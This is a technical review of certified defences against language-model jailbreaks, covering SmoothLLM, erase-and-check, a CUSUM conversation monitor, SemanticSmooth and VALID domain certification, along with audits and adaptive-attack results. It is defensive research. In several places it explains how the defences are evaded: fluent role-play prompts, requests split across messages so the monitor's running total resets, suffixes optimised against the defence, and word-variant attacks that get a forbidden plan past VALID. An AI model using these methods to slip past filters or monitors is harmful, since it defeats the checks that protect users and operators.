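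The theorem covers any defence that votes in this way. If each copy leads to a refusal with probability s, and

s ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)),

then the vote ends in a refusal with probability at least 1 − δ. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent trials can stray from its expected value. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but it is much looser than the exact binomial formula. For ten copies and a 95% success rate, the theorem requires s to be at least 0.89, while 0.70 is in fact enough. With two copies, a setting they recommend for speed, the theorem cannot guarantee more than 63%, even if every copy leads to a refusal and the vote cannot fail.

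The theorem does not show that s is large enough for any particular attack. To connect it with the amount of noise, Lin and colleagues assume

s(q) ≥ s(0) + Lq,

so that each additional unit of noise raises the refusal rate by at least L. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, and their argument needs a minimum rate. Nothing in the theory rules out an attack that hardly weakens as the noise grows. The paper never measures L. It also argues that rectification increases L because paraphrasing changes the prompt further, but a good paraphrase could equally restore an instruction that the noise had broken.

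The case for the method is therefore empirical. On Vicuna, the best version reduced GCG's success rate from 95.2% to zero and PAIR's from 98% to 20%. With this defence, Vicuna followed 36.7% of the instructions in a standard test, compared with 38.1% with no defence and 19.8% with SmoothLLM. This version uses a small network to choose the repair operation, trained with rewards for blocking jailbreaks and for answering ordinary questions well. How well the network chooses for a new kind of attack depends on how closely that attack resembles the training examples.

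### Erasing the attack

Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, makes no assumptions about fragility. It uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To protect against suffixes of up to d tokens, it runs the filter on the full prompt and on each version with the last 1 to d tokens removed. If the filter flags any of these, the method labels the whole prompt harmful.

The guarantee holds because, if an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the erased versions is the original request. If the filter flags that request, the program flags the attacked prompt.

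The worst-case certificate covers every suffix of up to d tokens, regardless of its wording or how the attacker found it. It also holds for a randomized filter, in which case the program flags the attacked prompt at least as often as the filter flags the original request.

Kumar and colleagues only had to run the filter on unaltered harmful requests to find the certified detection rate. Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, flagged 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests. These rates are the same for every d because the original request is always among the versions the program checks.

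The perfect score may not carry over to other requests. Even if the test requests were a random sample of everything attackers ask, 120 successes out of 120 would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 97.5%, at 95% confidence. The test requests also came from AdvBench, as did the 400 training requests. Robey and colleagues point out that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests are near-identical requests for bomb-building instructions, so the filter's training data probably included close variants of some test requests.

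The theorem treats a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which leaves a small gap in the guarantee for typed text. If an attacker adds letters to the end of the request's last word, the tokenizer may merge them into a different token. For example, "bomb" followed by "s" may become the single token "bombs", and then erasing tokens cannot produce a version that ends in "bomb". Erasing characters instead of tokens would close the gap, but the filter would have to run more times.

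### The price of checking every version

Attackers can also add tokens elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues extend the method to insertion, where the attacker places one continuous block anywhere in the prompt, and to infusion, where the added tokens may be scattered. The proof is the same, provided that the program tries every possible block or every possible set of tokens. For a prompt of n tokens, the cost rises steeply. The last column gives the number of versions for a 16-token request with 20 added tokens:

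| Where the attacker adds tokens | Growth in the number of versions | Versions to check, with n = 36 and d = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the end (suffix) | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere (insertion) | nd | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere (infusion) | nᵈ | about 55 billion |

Protecting against k separate blocks requires checking on the order of (nd)ᵏ versions of the prompt. In the infusion tests, DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds per prompt to cover two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six.

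Every additional version is also another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. On safe prompts, the suffix form with d = 20 was right 97% of the time with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. In the insertion form, DistilBERT did equally well even with blocks of up to 30 tokens, but Llama 2 was noticeably less accurate and was tested only up to 12 tokens. Instructing Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request is unclear or incomplete helped keep false alarms down, as did including fragments of safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data.

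These were easy prompts, though. ChatGPT wrote them as short questions on subjects such as Halloween traditions, averaging about 14 tokens. A 14-token prompt has only 105 continuous blocks to erase, so raising the limit from 20 tokens to 30 adds almost no shortened versions to check. A 1,000-token document has nearly 20,000 blocks of up to 20 tokens. If the filter wrongly flagged one shortened version in 10,000, independently of the others, it would reject 86% of harmless documents of that length.

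Lin and colleagues measured a much larger drop in performance on instructions that ask for a particular format or style. Adding erase-and-check reduced the share of instructions that Vicuna followed from 38.1% to 19.3%, and GPT-3.5's share from 63.2% to 47.2%.

Kumar and colleagues do not guarantee that a safe prompt will still be classified as safe under attack, arguing that users have no reason to make their own harmless prompts look harmful. But a chatbot may also read web pages or emails, and a stranger could put a harmful-looking sentence in one of these to stop the chatbot from working.

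The certificate is so strong because of this one-sidedness. Kumar and colleagues compare it with a majority rule, which flags a prompt only if the filter flags a majority of the erased versions. The majority rule can certify a suffix of at most d/2 tokens, and only if the filter flags more versions of the original request than the suffix has tokens. Requests in AdvBench average 16 tokens, so the majority rule could not certify a 20-token suffix for a typical request even if the filter flagged every version of it. Chen and colleagues use the same advantage when they block a prompt because a small share of its copies look harmful.

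Checking only some of the erased versions is faster but weakens the guarantee. A variant called RandEC checks a random 30% of them, which takes about 0.03 seconds per prompt. It detected more than 90% of attacks that used GCG suffixes, because the filter also flags many versions that are a few tokens longer or shorter than the original request. The proof applies only when the sample includes the exact original request, which happens 30% of the time, so the guaranteed detection rate is at most 30%.

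### When added words change the request

The detection rate stays at 92% or 100% for any value of d. If d is as long as the prompt, the program checks every possible beginning of the prompt, so its guarantee covers suffixes of any length. Such an unlimited radius is suspect because, as Chen and colleagues point out, added words can change what a prompt asks for.

Erase-and-check has to flag the ordinary request "Explain how to make a bomb disposal robot", because erasing the last two words leaves the harmful request "Explain how to make a bomb". A better filter cannot fix this because, by the theorem, if the filter correctly flags the shorter request, erase-and-check must wrongly flag the longer one.

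Insertion and infusion create more cases in which a harmless prompt contains a harmful one, because deleting a few words from the middle can turn "how to stop people who build" into "how to build". The false-alarm tests hardly measure this problem, since deleting a few words seldom makes a general-knowledge question dangerous. News reports, crime fiction and questions about safety would be a harder test.

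The method is most convincing when d is small, or when the added text is gibberish that cannot change the meaning. The certificate applies whether or not the added text is gibberish. The operator has to choose a d for which the false alarms are acceptable.

Whatever d the operator chooses, the certificate covers only the filter's label for the prompt, not the chatbot's answer.

### Comparing the assumptions

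*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) lists the assumptions behind six jailbreak defences. It calls the certificates of SmoothLLM and erase-and-check conditional, because neither covers an attack written as one fluent request with no separate suffix to damage or erase.

Erase-and-check's guarantee assumes a limit on how the attacker changes the text, which anyone can check by comparing the original request with the attacked prompt. SmoothLLM's guarantee instead depends on an assumption about how the model responds to the attack, and that response can differ between two suffixes of the same length. A worst-case certificate covers every attack in its perturbation set, including those nobody has invented yet, whereas SmoothLLM's certificate can fail for a new suffix of the same form as the old ones.

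The audit also covers monitors that watch a whole conversation to catch users who split a harmful request across several messages. Earlier work on these monitors did not specify how to combine evidence from different messages, so Pratap and colleagues add a classical method called CUSUM. Each message gets a score, which is positive if the message looks more like part of an attack than part of an ordinary conversation. The monitor keeps a running total of the scores, resets it to zero whenever it would become negative, and stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold.

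Suppose a monitor keeps a running total in which suspicious messages score 2 and ordinary ones score −1, and the threshold is 5. Three suspicious messages in a row stop the conversation. But if the user sends two ordinary messages after each suspicious one, the total keeps returning to zero and never reaches the threshold.

Lorden proved that, when false alarms are rare, CUSUM has essentially the shortest worst-case detection delay of any rule with the same false-alarm rate. The proof assumes that the average score is negative in ordinary conversations and positive once an attack begins. An attacker who makes each message look harmless removes that difference. The result also covers only rules that use the same scores, so even the best of them may miss the attack.

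The other three defences in the audit, which look for improbable text, paraphrase the prompt, or mask and restore words, have no certificate against jailbreaks. The table compares the methods that have a guarantee, along with the word-level certificates of Chen and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues. These word-level certificates assume a limit on how many words the attacker replaces, but nothing about fragility.

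| Method | What the attack must be like | What follows if it is | Where the numbers come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothLLM | A suffix that fails exactly when k or more characters change | The probability that the vote defeats it, ignoring noise in the request | An assumed k |
| (k, ε) version | A suffix that works on at most a share ε of copies with k or more changes | A lower bound on that probability | Curves fitted to GCG and PAIR |
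| Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing | Each repaired copy leads to a refusal often enough | A lower bound on the probability of a refusal | The paper does not measure the required rate |
| Erase-and-check | At most d tokens added to an intact request that the filter recognizes | The filter's label for the prompt is "harmful" | The filter's results on unaltered requests |
| CUSUM monitor | Messages whose average score becomes positive when the attack begins | Nearly the shortest possible worst-case delay | Scores from sample conversations |
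| Word masking or removal | At most d words replaced | The majority label, or the detector's "harmful" label, does not change | Votes on copies of the unaltered prompt |

Before any attack exists, the operator can measure everything needed for the guarantees of erase-and-check and the word-level certificates, but the guarantees of SmoothLLM and its two successors require knowing how the model will respond to a prompt the attacker has not yet written.

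## Do those assumptions hold for the jailbreaks people use?

Many jailbreaks that people share online are fluent prose. They wrap a forbidden request in a story, give the chatbot a role to play, or describe a situation in which answering seems acceptable. Such a prompt has no gibberish suffix to erase, and a few typos do not change its meaning. In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of how jailbreak defences perform against these prompts.

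### An audit with fluent prompts

The researchers assembled 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and some that they wrote themselves. The prompts averaged about 400 tokens. They tested these on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, first with no defence and then with each of five defences: SmoothLLM, erase-and-check, self-denoising (which masks and restores words), a perplexity filter that blocks improbable text, and semantic smoothing, which votes over rewritten versions of the prompt.

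The team tested a sixth defence, the conversation monitor, separately on requests split over several messages. The audit produced 13,800 records in all, with a prompt counted several times if the team tested it at several settings of the same defence.

Pratap and colleagues call a jailbreak semantic if it reads like ordinary text and can't be neutralized by deleting any short piece of it. This definition excludes the attacks that SmoothLLM and erase-and-check were designed to stop. The audit therefore measures how the defences perform when their assumptions fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often the assumptions fail among public jailbreaks.

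These are the percentages of single-message attacks that succeeded:

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest of the other four models | Mean of all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24 | 56 | 0 | 13.3 |
| SmoothLLM | 38 | 49 | 4 | 15.2 |
| Erase-and-check | 20 | 43 | 11 | 13.2 |
| Self-denoising | 36 | 28 | 0 | 10.7 |
| Semantic smoothing | 32 | 62.5 | 1.5 | 16.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 11 | 52 | 5 | 11.5 |

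Before looking at the data, the team wrote down how each defence should perform if its assumption failed. For SmoothLLM, they predicted that attacks would succeed at least as often as with no defence, however many copies the vote included. The mean success rate fits this prediction, although Granite's rate fell by seven points. Their prediction for erase-and-check was more specific, and so a better test. If the harmful content is spread through the whole prompt, erasing more of the ending should make no difference. The success rate was 13.16% whether the program erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt (an average of 198 tokens at the 50% setting).

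The results for self-denoising matched the prediction less well. Pratap and colleagues expected the model to rebuild the attack from the words left after masking, so the results would follow the model's own behaviour. But Granite's rate halved, from 56% to 28%, a drop too large to attribute to chance. They suggest that masking sometimes removed enough of the role-play to make Granite refuse.

### Why the theorems survive

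Each guarantee covers only attacks with a certain property. These prompts were chosen because they lack it, so the results don't contradict any theorem.

SmoothLLM's formula gives the vote a guaranteed success rate of zero if a jailbreak still works after more character changes than the program makes.

The erase-and-check theorem still holds if we treat an entire fluent jailbreak as the original request, but it then guarantees only that adding a suffix cannot make the jailbreak harder to detect. This gives no protection if the filter misses the jailbreak without a suffix.

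Some fluent jailbreaks may contain the original request word for word, with a story before and after it. In principle, erase-and-check can handle these by treating the story as two inserted blocks. For a 400-token prompt and blocks of up to 200 tokens, it would have to check on the order of six billion versions.

The word-level certificates do not help either, because they cover only a few replaced tokens and a story adds hundreds. Chen and colleagues list long natural prompts among the attacks they cannot certify against.

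### How far to trust the figures

The differences between the means are small. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so no defence could improve their results, and the means depend almost entirely on Phi-4 and Granite.

The attack success rate against Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. This is the most worrying result, because it suggests that a defence can make a model less safe. Pratap and colleagues suspect that the random characters disrupt the wording that Phi-4's refusals depend on but leave the story intelligible. If so, more noise should make the problem worse, and they propose testing this.

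The vote itself could explain part of the rise. An attack that works on 75% of the copies wins a vote of ten copies about 92% of the time. But voting could raise an average success rate of 24% to at most about 30%, if ties count in favour of the defence. The rest of the rise would have to come from the noise or from chance. By the audit's own test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But the table contains 30 comparisons with the undefended models, and the team did not correct for the number of comparisons, so one such result is weak evidence.

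The runs also appear to have differed in ways unrelated to the defences. DeepSeek-R1 refused every prompt when undefended, but 11 of 100 attacks succeeded under erase-and-check. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times, so this is stronger statistical evidence of a change than the result for Phi-4. As published, erase-and-check only filters prompts, so it cannot have made the model answer prompts it would otherwise refuse.

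In 283 of the 1,800 erase-and-check records, the audit classes every shortened version of the prompt as unsafe, yet it counts 91 of those records as successful jailbreaks. Kumar and colleagues' rule blocks a prompt if even one version is flagged, so it should have blocked all 91. Either the program differed from the published method or "unsafe" in the audit means something other than the filter's label.

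An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, labeled which attacks had succeeded, and three people checked a subset of the labels. In the tests by Eiras and colleagues, the same judge flagged 12% of harmless answers, so its errors could account for differences of several points.

The audit gives stronger evidence that the defences fail to protect models than that they cause harm. Granite still answered more than 40% of the prompts under either SmoothLLM or erase-and-check, although nobody had adapted the prompts to either defence. Choosing another model helped much more, since four models with no defence did better than Phi-4 or Granite did with any defence.

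### Requests split over several messages

That ranking did not hold in conversations. For the monitor test, Pratap and colleagues spread each request over four messages so that each message looked harmless by itself. The attacks succeeded in 42% of 6,000 conversations. They succeeded 76% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every attack made in one message, and 5% of the time against OLMo 3.1.

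The 42% cannot be compared with the single-message figures, because the conversations were different and the monitor was running throughout. The number of attacks the monitor prevented is also unknown, because there was no matching test of undefended models.

In the audit, the monitor raised an alarm in 306 of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a jailbreak, or 12%. The paper that proposed this type of monitor had reported a defence success rate of 93% on its own benchmark. Pratap and colleagues think the harmful steps in that benchmark were easier to recognize one at a time. The proof for their own version of the monitor requires the average suspicion score to become positive once the attack begins, and in these conversations it apparently did not.

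The monitor also raised an alarm in 15% of the conversations that did not end in a jailbreak. The audit calls these false alarms, but this part of the test consisted of attacks, so some of the alarms may have correctly identified failed attacks. The pooled figures also combine two methods of scoring messages, a keyword search for half of the records and a language model for the other half.

### Attackers who know the defence

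The people who wrote the audit's prompts did not know which defence they would face. An attacker who does know can optimize against it, which can completely change the result.

Chen and colleagues tested four defences that use no randomness: a perplexity filter, examples of refusals added to the prompt, a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly, and adversarial training. When the attacker optimized suffixes against the bare model without knowing about the defence, the reminder stopped every suffix aimed at Llama 2 and 86% of those aimed at Vicuna. In a white-box attack, where the attacker had full access to the model and the defence, the same search program got past the reminder every time on both models, and the other three defences stopped at most 2% of attacks.

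Chen and colleagues still consider such defences the most practical available, because real attackers seldom have full access. But success against an attacker who doesn't know the defence is weak evidence that it would stop one who does.

Defences that add random noise seemed to do much better in the white-box test. SmoothLLM stopped 62% to 68% of the attacks, and masking or replacing whole tokens stopped 80% to 88%. These scores are high partly because noise makes the attacker's search harder. The attack program improves a suffix by making small changes and keeping those that raise its score, but with noise the same suffix scores differently each time, so the effect of a small change is hard to detect. The search did not settle on a solution within 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against treating token masking's higher score as evidence that it is safer than SmoothLLM. Masking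 adds more randomness, which may only have made the search harder.

As evidence that successful suffixes exist, they give a suffix that is simply an instruction not to answer. This suffix can change a detector's label, but it is weaker evidence about jailbreaks because a model that obeys it gives no harmful answer.

An attacker can avoid the noise by running the suffix search on a substitute for the defended system, as Robey and colleagues did with SmoothLLM, but the attack's success then depends on how well the substitute imitates the defence.

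Attacks that reword the whole prompt, such as PAIR, can target the defended system directly. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, compared reused attacks, made for the undefended model, with adaptive attacks run against each defence. They used PAIR and AutoDAN, which refines handwritten jailbreaks by a process modelled on natural selection. These are the success rates on Vicuna-13B, in percent:

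| Defence | PAIR, reused | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, reused | AutoDAN, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 76 | 100 | 90 |
| SmoothLLM (scattered replacements) | 46 | 48 | 56 | 56 |
| Erase-and-check | 10 | 28 | 2 | 60 |
| SemanticSmooth | 20 | 34 | 26 | 42 |

The undefended rates differ between the two kinds of test, so small changes within a row mean little, but the increase from 2% to 60% for erase-and-check is large. This doesn't contradict its certificate, which covers only adding a few tokens to a recognizable request, because AutoDAN does more than that. Outside the certificate, though, erase-and-check's protection depended on the attacker not trying to get around it.

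Lin and colleagues found smaller differences when they ran PAIR against the defended Vicuna-7B. PAIR's success rate rose from 52% to 60% against SmoothLLM and from 6% to 12% against erase-and-check. They also tested AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several strategies, using prompts made for the undefended model. It succeeded 52% of the time against SmoothLLM, 37% against erase-and-check and 80% with no defence.

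These tests are still weak by the standard of *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), because they run existing attack programs without redesigning them for the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 defences and gave them large computing budgets. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

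None of the 12 defences used smoothing or erase-and-check, so the study gives no success rate for either, but its results are relevant to methods that rely on a detector. Nasr and colleagues attacked four detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions that a third party hides in material a model will read. An automated search that could see the detector's score succeeded against three of them more than 90% of the time and against the fourth 71% of the time. Erase-and-check and the word-level certificates also use detectors, and their proofs don't make those detectors harder to fool with attacks outside the certified set.

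The study also suggests that a failed automated attack is only limited evidence of robustness. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a contest collectively broke every case. Noise removes the stable scores that a suffix search relies on, but people who write prompts by trial and error do not need those scores.

### Rewriting the prompt

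SemanticSmooth, in the last row of the table above, is the main attempt to extend smoothing to fluent attacks. Ji and colleagues use a language model to rewrite the prompt several times, whereas SmoothLLM adds typing errors to copies of it. The model rewrites the prompt using seven operations, which Lin and colleagues later borrowed to repair damaged copies. The vote then works as in SmoothLLM.

A summary may drop the story and keep the request, so that the chatbot recognizes and refuses it. Ji and colleagues trained a small network on successful jailbreaks and ordinary instructions to choose the operations for each prompt. It learned to choose summaries and reformatting more often for jailbreaks, and lighter edits more often for ordinary prompts. The training data included no AutoDAN attacks, yet the defence reduced the success rate of reused AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna from 100% to 26%.

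The defence made Vicuna and GPT-3.5 only slightly less useful to ordinary users. Vicuna followed 44.2% of the instructions in a standard test, compared with 46.8% without the defence and 22.9% with erase-and-check. Llama 2's score fell much more, from 44.7% to 31.1%.

When Vicuna paraphrased prompts that contained gibberish suffixes, it often turned the gibberish into a readable instruction, such as a request for a certain tone or output format. Ji and colleagues showed people one of Vicuna's answers and two paraphrased prompts, and asked which prompt had produced the answer. The participants chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some suffixes that look meaningless to people therefore seem to carry a meaning that the model uses, and a paraphrase could preserve that meaning in fluent form.

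A faithful rewrite can also preserve a fluent attack. Pratap and colleagues found that attacks on semantic smoothing had a mean success rate of 16%, the highest of any single-message condition in their audit. They probably tested it without the trained network, since they only audited defences that need no fine-tuning. Their prompts and models also differed from those of Ji and colleagues, so both results can be right.

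Chen and colleagues saw a clearer loss of safety when they added random noise to prompts and used a text diffusion model to restore them. One attack fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Vicuna resisted it 66% of the time with no defense, 30% with masking and restoration, and 16% with random replacement and restoration. Llama 3's resistance fell from 86% to 69% and 73%, respectively. They write that Llama 2 became less safe too, but their table gives 100% throughout. They say the likely cause is that restoration made the harmful requests less obvious. But the same treatment raised Vicuna's resistance to ordinary GCG suffixes from zero to 98%.

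SemanticSmooth has no certificate, and the usual proof cannot supply one. That proof requires a known overlap between the noisy copies of two similar inputs, and nobody knows the overlap when a language model writes the copies. An attacker can choose which word of a prompt to change, and changing one word might produce an entirely different set of summaries. The rewriting model also takes the attacker's text as input, so an attacker could design a prompt to influence both the rewrite and the answer.

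## Can a bound hold for every possible prompt?

The word-level certificates and erase-and-check do not cover jailbreaks written as long stories. Domain certification, which Emde and colleagues introduced in February 2025, does cover them because it limits the probability that the model produces any given forbidden text, whatever the prompt.

The method is for chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering health questions. The operator sorts all possible texts into three groups. The target domain contains on-topic texts. The forbidden set F contains off-topic texts that someone might want to extract or that could do harm, such as a plan for tax fraud. F can also include love poems, because generating them for users adds to the operator's computing costs. The third group contains all other texts, such as "The sky is blue" repeated three times, which are off-topic but harmless and which the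 certificate doesn't cover.

Write M(y|x) for the probability that the system returns the text y when the prompt is x. An atomic certificate for y is a number ε_y such that

M(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.

A domain certificate is a single bound ε that holds for every text in F, so it must be at least as large as the largest atomic certificate.

### The source of the idea in copyright

To win a copyright case in the United States, the owner of a work must show that the defendant had access to it and produced something substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned these two conditions into a definition. For each copyrighted work C, they take a "safe" model that never saw C in training and so could reproduce it only by coincidence. In the strictest version of their definition, a model p is k-near access-free if, for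 every prompt x, work C and output y,

p(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y|x).

Summing this inequality over all outputs that resemble C gives the same inequality for the whole set. If the safe model produces such an output with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰ and k is 20, p produces one with probability at most 2⁻²⁸⁰.

Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much compute. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two halves, with each work in only one, and train a model on each half, so that one of the two models is trained without any given work. A third model, trained on all the data, generates outputs, and a filter keeps an output only if its probability under that model is at most 2ᵏ times its probability under each of the other two.

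They tried this on small photographs, after adding enough copies of two pictures to make up about 2% of the training data. With k = 500, the filter removed 3.5% of the generated images, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model copied either picture. Even with a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, they estimate that the bound for an exact copy is far below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, because a typical image of this kind has a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰.

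The safe model receives the prompt too, so if a user writes "print the following text" and pastes in C, the safe model prints C, and the definition allows p to do the same. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor for what people paste into it. For jailbreaks it would be a serious gap, because a prompt that fools the safe model makes the right-hand side of the inequality large and the bound vacuous.

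### The VALID algorithm

Emde and colleagues close this gap by never showing the prompt to the safe model. Their algorithm, VALID, uses a capable general model L and a small guide model G, which they train only on material from the target domain. It works like this:

1. L writes an answer y, of N tokens, to the prompt x.
2. The program calculates L(y|x), the probability that L gives this answer, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives the same text without any prompt.
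3. If log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) is at most kN, the program returns y.
4. Otherwise it discards y and starts again. After T failed attempts it abstains.

The threshold k is the maximum number of bits per token by which L may exceed the guide. Suppose L gives every token of an answer a probability of 0.1. If the guide gives each token 0.05, the difference is 1 bit per token. If the guide gives 0.01, it is 3.3 bits. A threshold of k = 2 accepts the first answer and rejects the second, however long they are. A fixed limit of 10 bits per answer would not work, because the program would reject the first kind of answer beyond ten tokens and accept the second kind up to three.

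The proof of the bound takes a few lines. Fix a text y and any prompt x. If L(y|x) is greater than 2^(kN)·G(y), the program rejects y every time, so M(y|x) is zero. If not, L writes y with probability at most 2^(kN)·G(y) in each attempt, and there are at most T attempts. In both cases

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound covers gibberish suffixes, role-play and attacks that nobody has invented yet. The proof also holds for any L, even one that is badly trained or sabotaged, as long as the program uses the true probability with which L produced the answer. Unlike randomized smoothing, the calculation involves no noisy copies of the input and no confidence level. Anyone who has the guide can compute the bound for a new text by running the guide on it once.

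The limit of T attempts matters for the proof. The filter of Vyas and colleagues keeps trying until it accepts an output, which multiplies the bound by 1/ν(x), where ν(x) is the chance that it accepts a single attempt. An attacker could look for a prompt that weakens the bound by making ν(x) tiny. With VALID, such a prompt only makes the system abstain after T attempts.

To get a forbidden text past the filter, an attacker has to keep the text improbable under the model L. Emde and colleagues use the answer "The cow drinks milk" as an example. If the filter rejects it as a reply to "What does a cow drink?", ordering the model to repeat the sentence makes it even harder to get through, because L(y|x) goes up. A vaguer question such as "Which animal drinks milk?" could get the sentence through, because L is less likely to give that answer.

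### What the experiments measured

Emde and colleagues built three systems, for medical questions, Shakespeare's plays and computing news. In the medical system, L was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. They trained the guide on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a collection based on biomedical research, and then on L's own answers to PubMedQA questions. They used non-medical answers from a general reading-comprehension dataset to represent the forbidden set. In the Shakespeare and news systems, L was a fine-tuned Gemma-2-2b, and the guides had 34 million and 109 million parameters respectively. Their forbidden samples included film reviews and an old Bible, which was included because its language is close to Shakespeare's.

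They set k so that the filter wrongly rejected 10% of permitted texts. In all three systems, 95% of the forbidden samples then had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰.

Any particular long text is improbable, so that number is less remarkable than it looks. If a model gives each token a probability of one half, a 34-token text has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰ even without a filter. The certificate is still useful because an attacker can make a particular text much more likely. An unprotected model told to repeat a sentence may do so almost every time.

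Emde and colleagues separate the two effects with the constriction ratio, which is L's probability for a forbidden text, given an ordinary prompt, divided by the certified bound. For medical questions, the median ratio was about 10²⁴, and 99% of the forbidden samples had a ratio above 10⁶.

Those samples came from existing datasets, whereas in use the filter has to judge what L writes. An appendix gives the ratios for L's own off-topic answers, with one attempt per prompt (T = 1):

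| Permitted answers wrongly rejected | Ratio at the 10th percentile | Median ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10⁻¹⁹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5% | 10⁻⁴² | 10¹⁸ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁸ | 10³³ |
| 20% | 10³ | 10⁵⁰ |

With a single attempt, the ratio is below 1 exactly when the filter accepts the answer, because the ratio and the filter both compare L(y|x) with 2^(kN)·G(y). So even without an attack, the filter let through at least a tenth of off-topic answers when it rejected 10% of permitted ones, and more than half when it rejected 1%.

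A domain certificate is harder to get than these medians because the worst text in the sample determines ε. Emde and colleagues measured how much certification lowers L's score on PubMedQA's 1,000 test questions. They counted a question as correct if L chose correctly among yes, no and maybe and the filter accepted the dataset's own written answer. L scored 73.4% without a filter, 66.7% with a certificate of ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with ε = 10⁻¹⁰. The test does not check text that L writes itself.

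Medical questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, gave much worse results. The score was 37.1% at ε = 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. Even a bound of 1 on the worst forbidden sample required a threshold so strict that the filter rejected many exam answers. The guide was trained on research questions, and exam answers partly differed from that data. Emde and colleagues expect that training the guide on similar questions would help.

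Allowing five attempts roughly halved the share of permitted answers that the system rejected when k was above 2, and raised the bound only fivefold. A larger guide was not always better. The guide with 27 million parameters was clearly worse, but the one with 60 million had slightly better median ratios than the one with 184 million, perhaps because the largest overfitted its limited training data.

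### From one text to the whole forbidden set

Emde and colleagues suggest how an operator could choose ε. A system that answers ten requests per second handles about 315 million a year. If the operator can tolerate one forbidden response a year, they recommend ε of about 10⁻⁹.

This works if only one text is forbidden. With ε = 10⁻⁹, the system returns any particular text at most 0.3 times a year on average, even if every request is an attack. For a sample of a thousand forbidden texts, the limit rises to an average of 315 forbidden responses a year, and the full set of forbidden texts is vastly larger.

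The following calculation is not in their paper. Suppose a plan for tax fraud has 100 tokens and each position can hold any of four interchangeable words. That makes 4¹⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰, versions of the plan. An attacker finds a prompt that makes L write one of them at random, so L gives each word a probability of 1/4. The guide, which knows nothing about tax, gives each of these words 1/16. The difference is 2 bits per token, so with k = 2 and T = 1 the filter accepts every version. The certified bound for each version is

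2²⁰⁰ × (1/16)¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻²⁰⁰,

or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. That is correct for each version, and the attacker gets a plan for tax fraud every time.

A bound for the whole set follows by adding up the bounds for its members. If all the texts in F have N tokens, the probability that the system returns any of them is at most

2^(kN) · T · G(F),

where G(F) is the guide's total probability of writing something forbidden. This is below 1 only if G(F) is below 2^(−kN)/T. In the example, G(F) is exactly 2⁻²⁰⁰, and the bound for the set is exactly 1.

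Nobody can check such a condition by sampling. If a billion texts sampled from the guide included no forbidden ones, that would show that G(F) is below a few in a billion, but the condition requires something around 10⁻⁶⁰. A guide that gives certain words zero probability would prevent the system from ever returning a text that contains them, but a plain word filter can do that too. Emde and colleagues call the sum over the forbidden set intractable, because the set grows exponentially with the length of the text and is hard to describe, and they use the largest single bound instead.

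The same arithmetic gives a more useful bound in the copyright setting, because the forbidden set for one work contains only texts close to that work. A bound on single texts is also useful when the exact wording matters, as with a password or a passage from a novel.

Repeated requests weaken the guarantee further. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can be near access-free and still let users copy a work word for word, and notes that the definition gives no guarantee when a user sends many prompts. Domain certificates have a similar weakness. Suppose a 100-token text has a bound of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and an attacker requests it in ten pieces of ten tokens. If the bound divides evenly, each piece has a bound of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. An attacker who can recognize the right pieces may then need only about ten million requests to collect them all. This attack might not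 work, but the certificate doesn't rule it out.

### What the guide cannot judge

The guide does not receive the prompt, so it cannot use the question to interpret an answer. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due. The filter might also accept that answer to a question about how often to shower, where it would be bad advice. They suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

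The guide is also so small that it may not distinguish two similar sentences with opposite meanings, such as advice to take a medicine and advice to avoid it. Emde and colleagues therefore say the method can keep a model on topic but probably can't align it. For example, a fluent medical answer that recommends a dangerous dose is still on topic.

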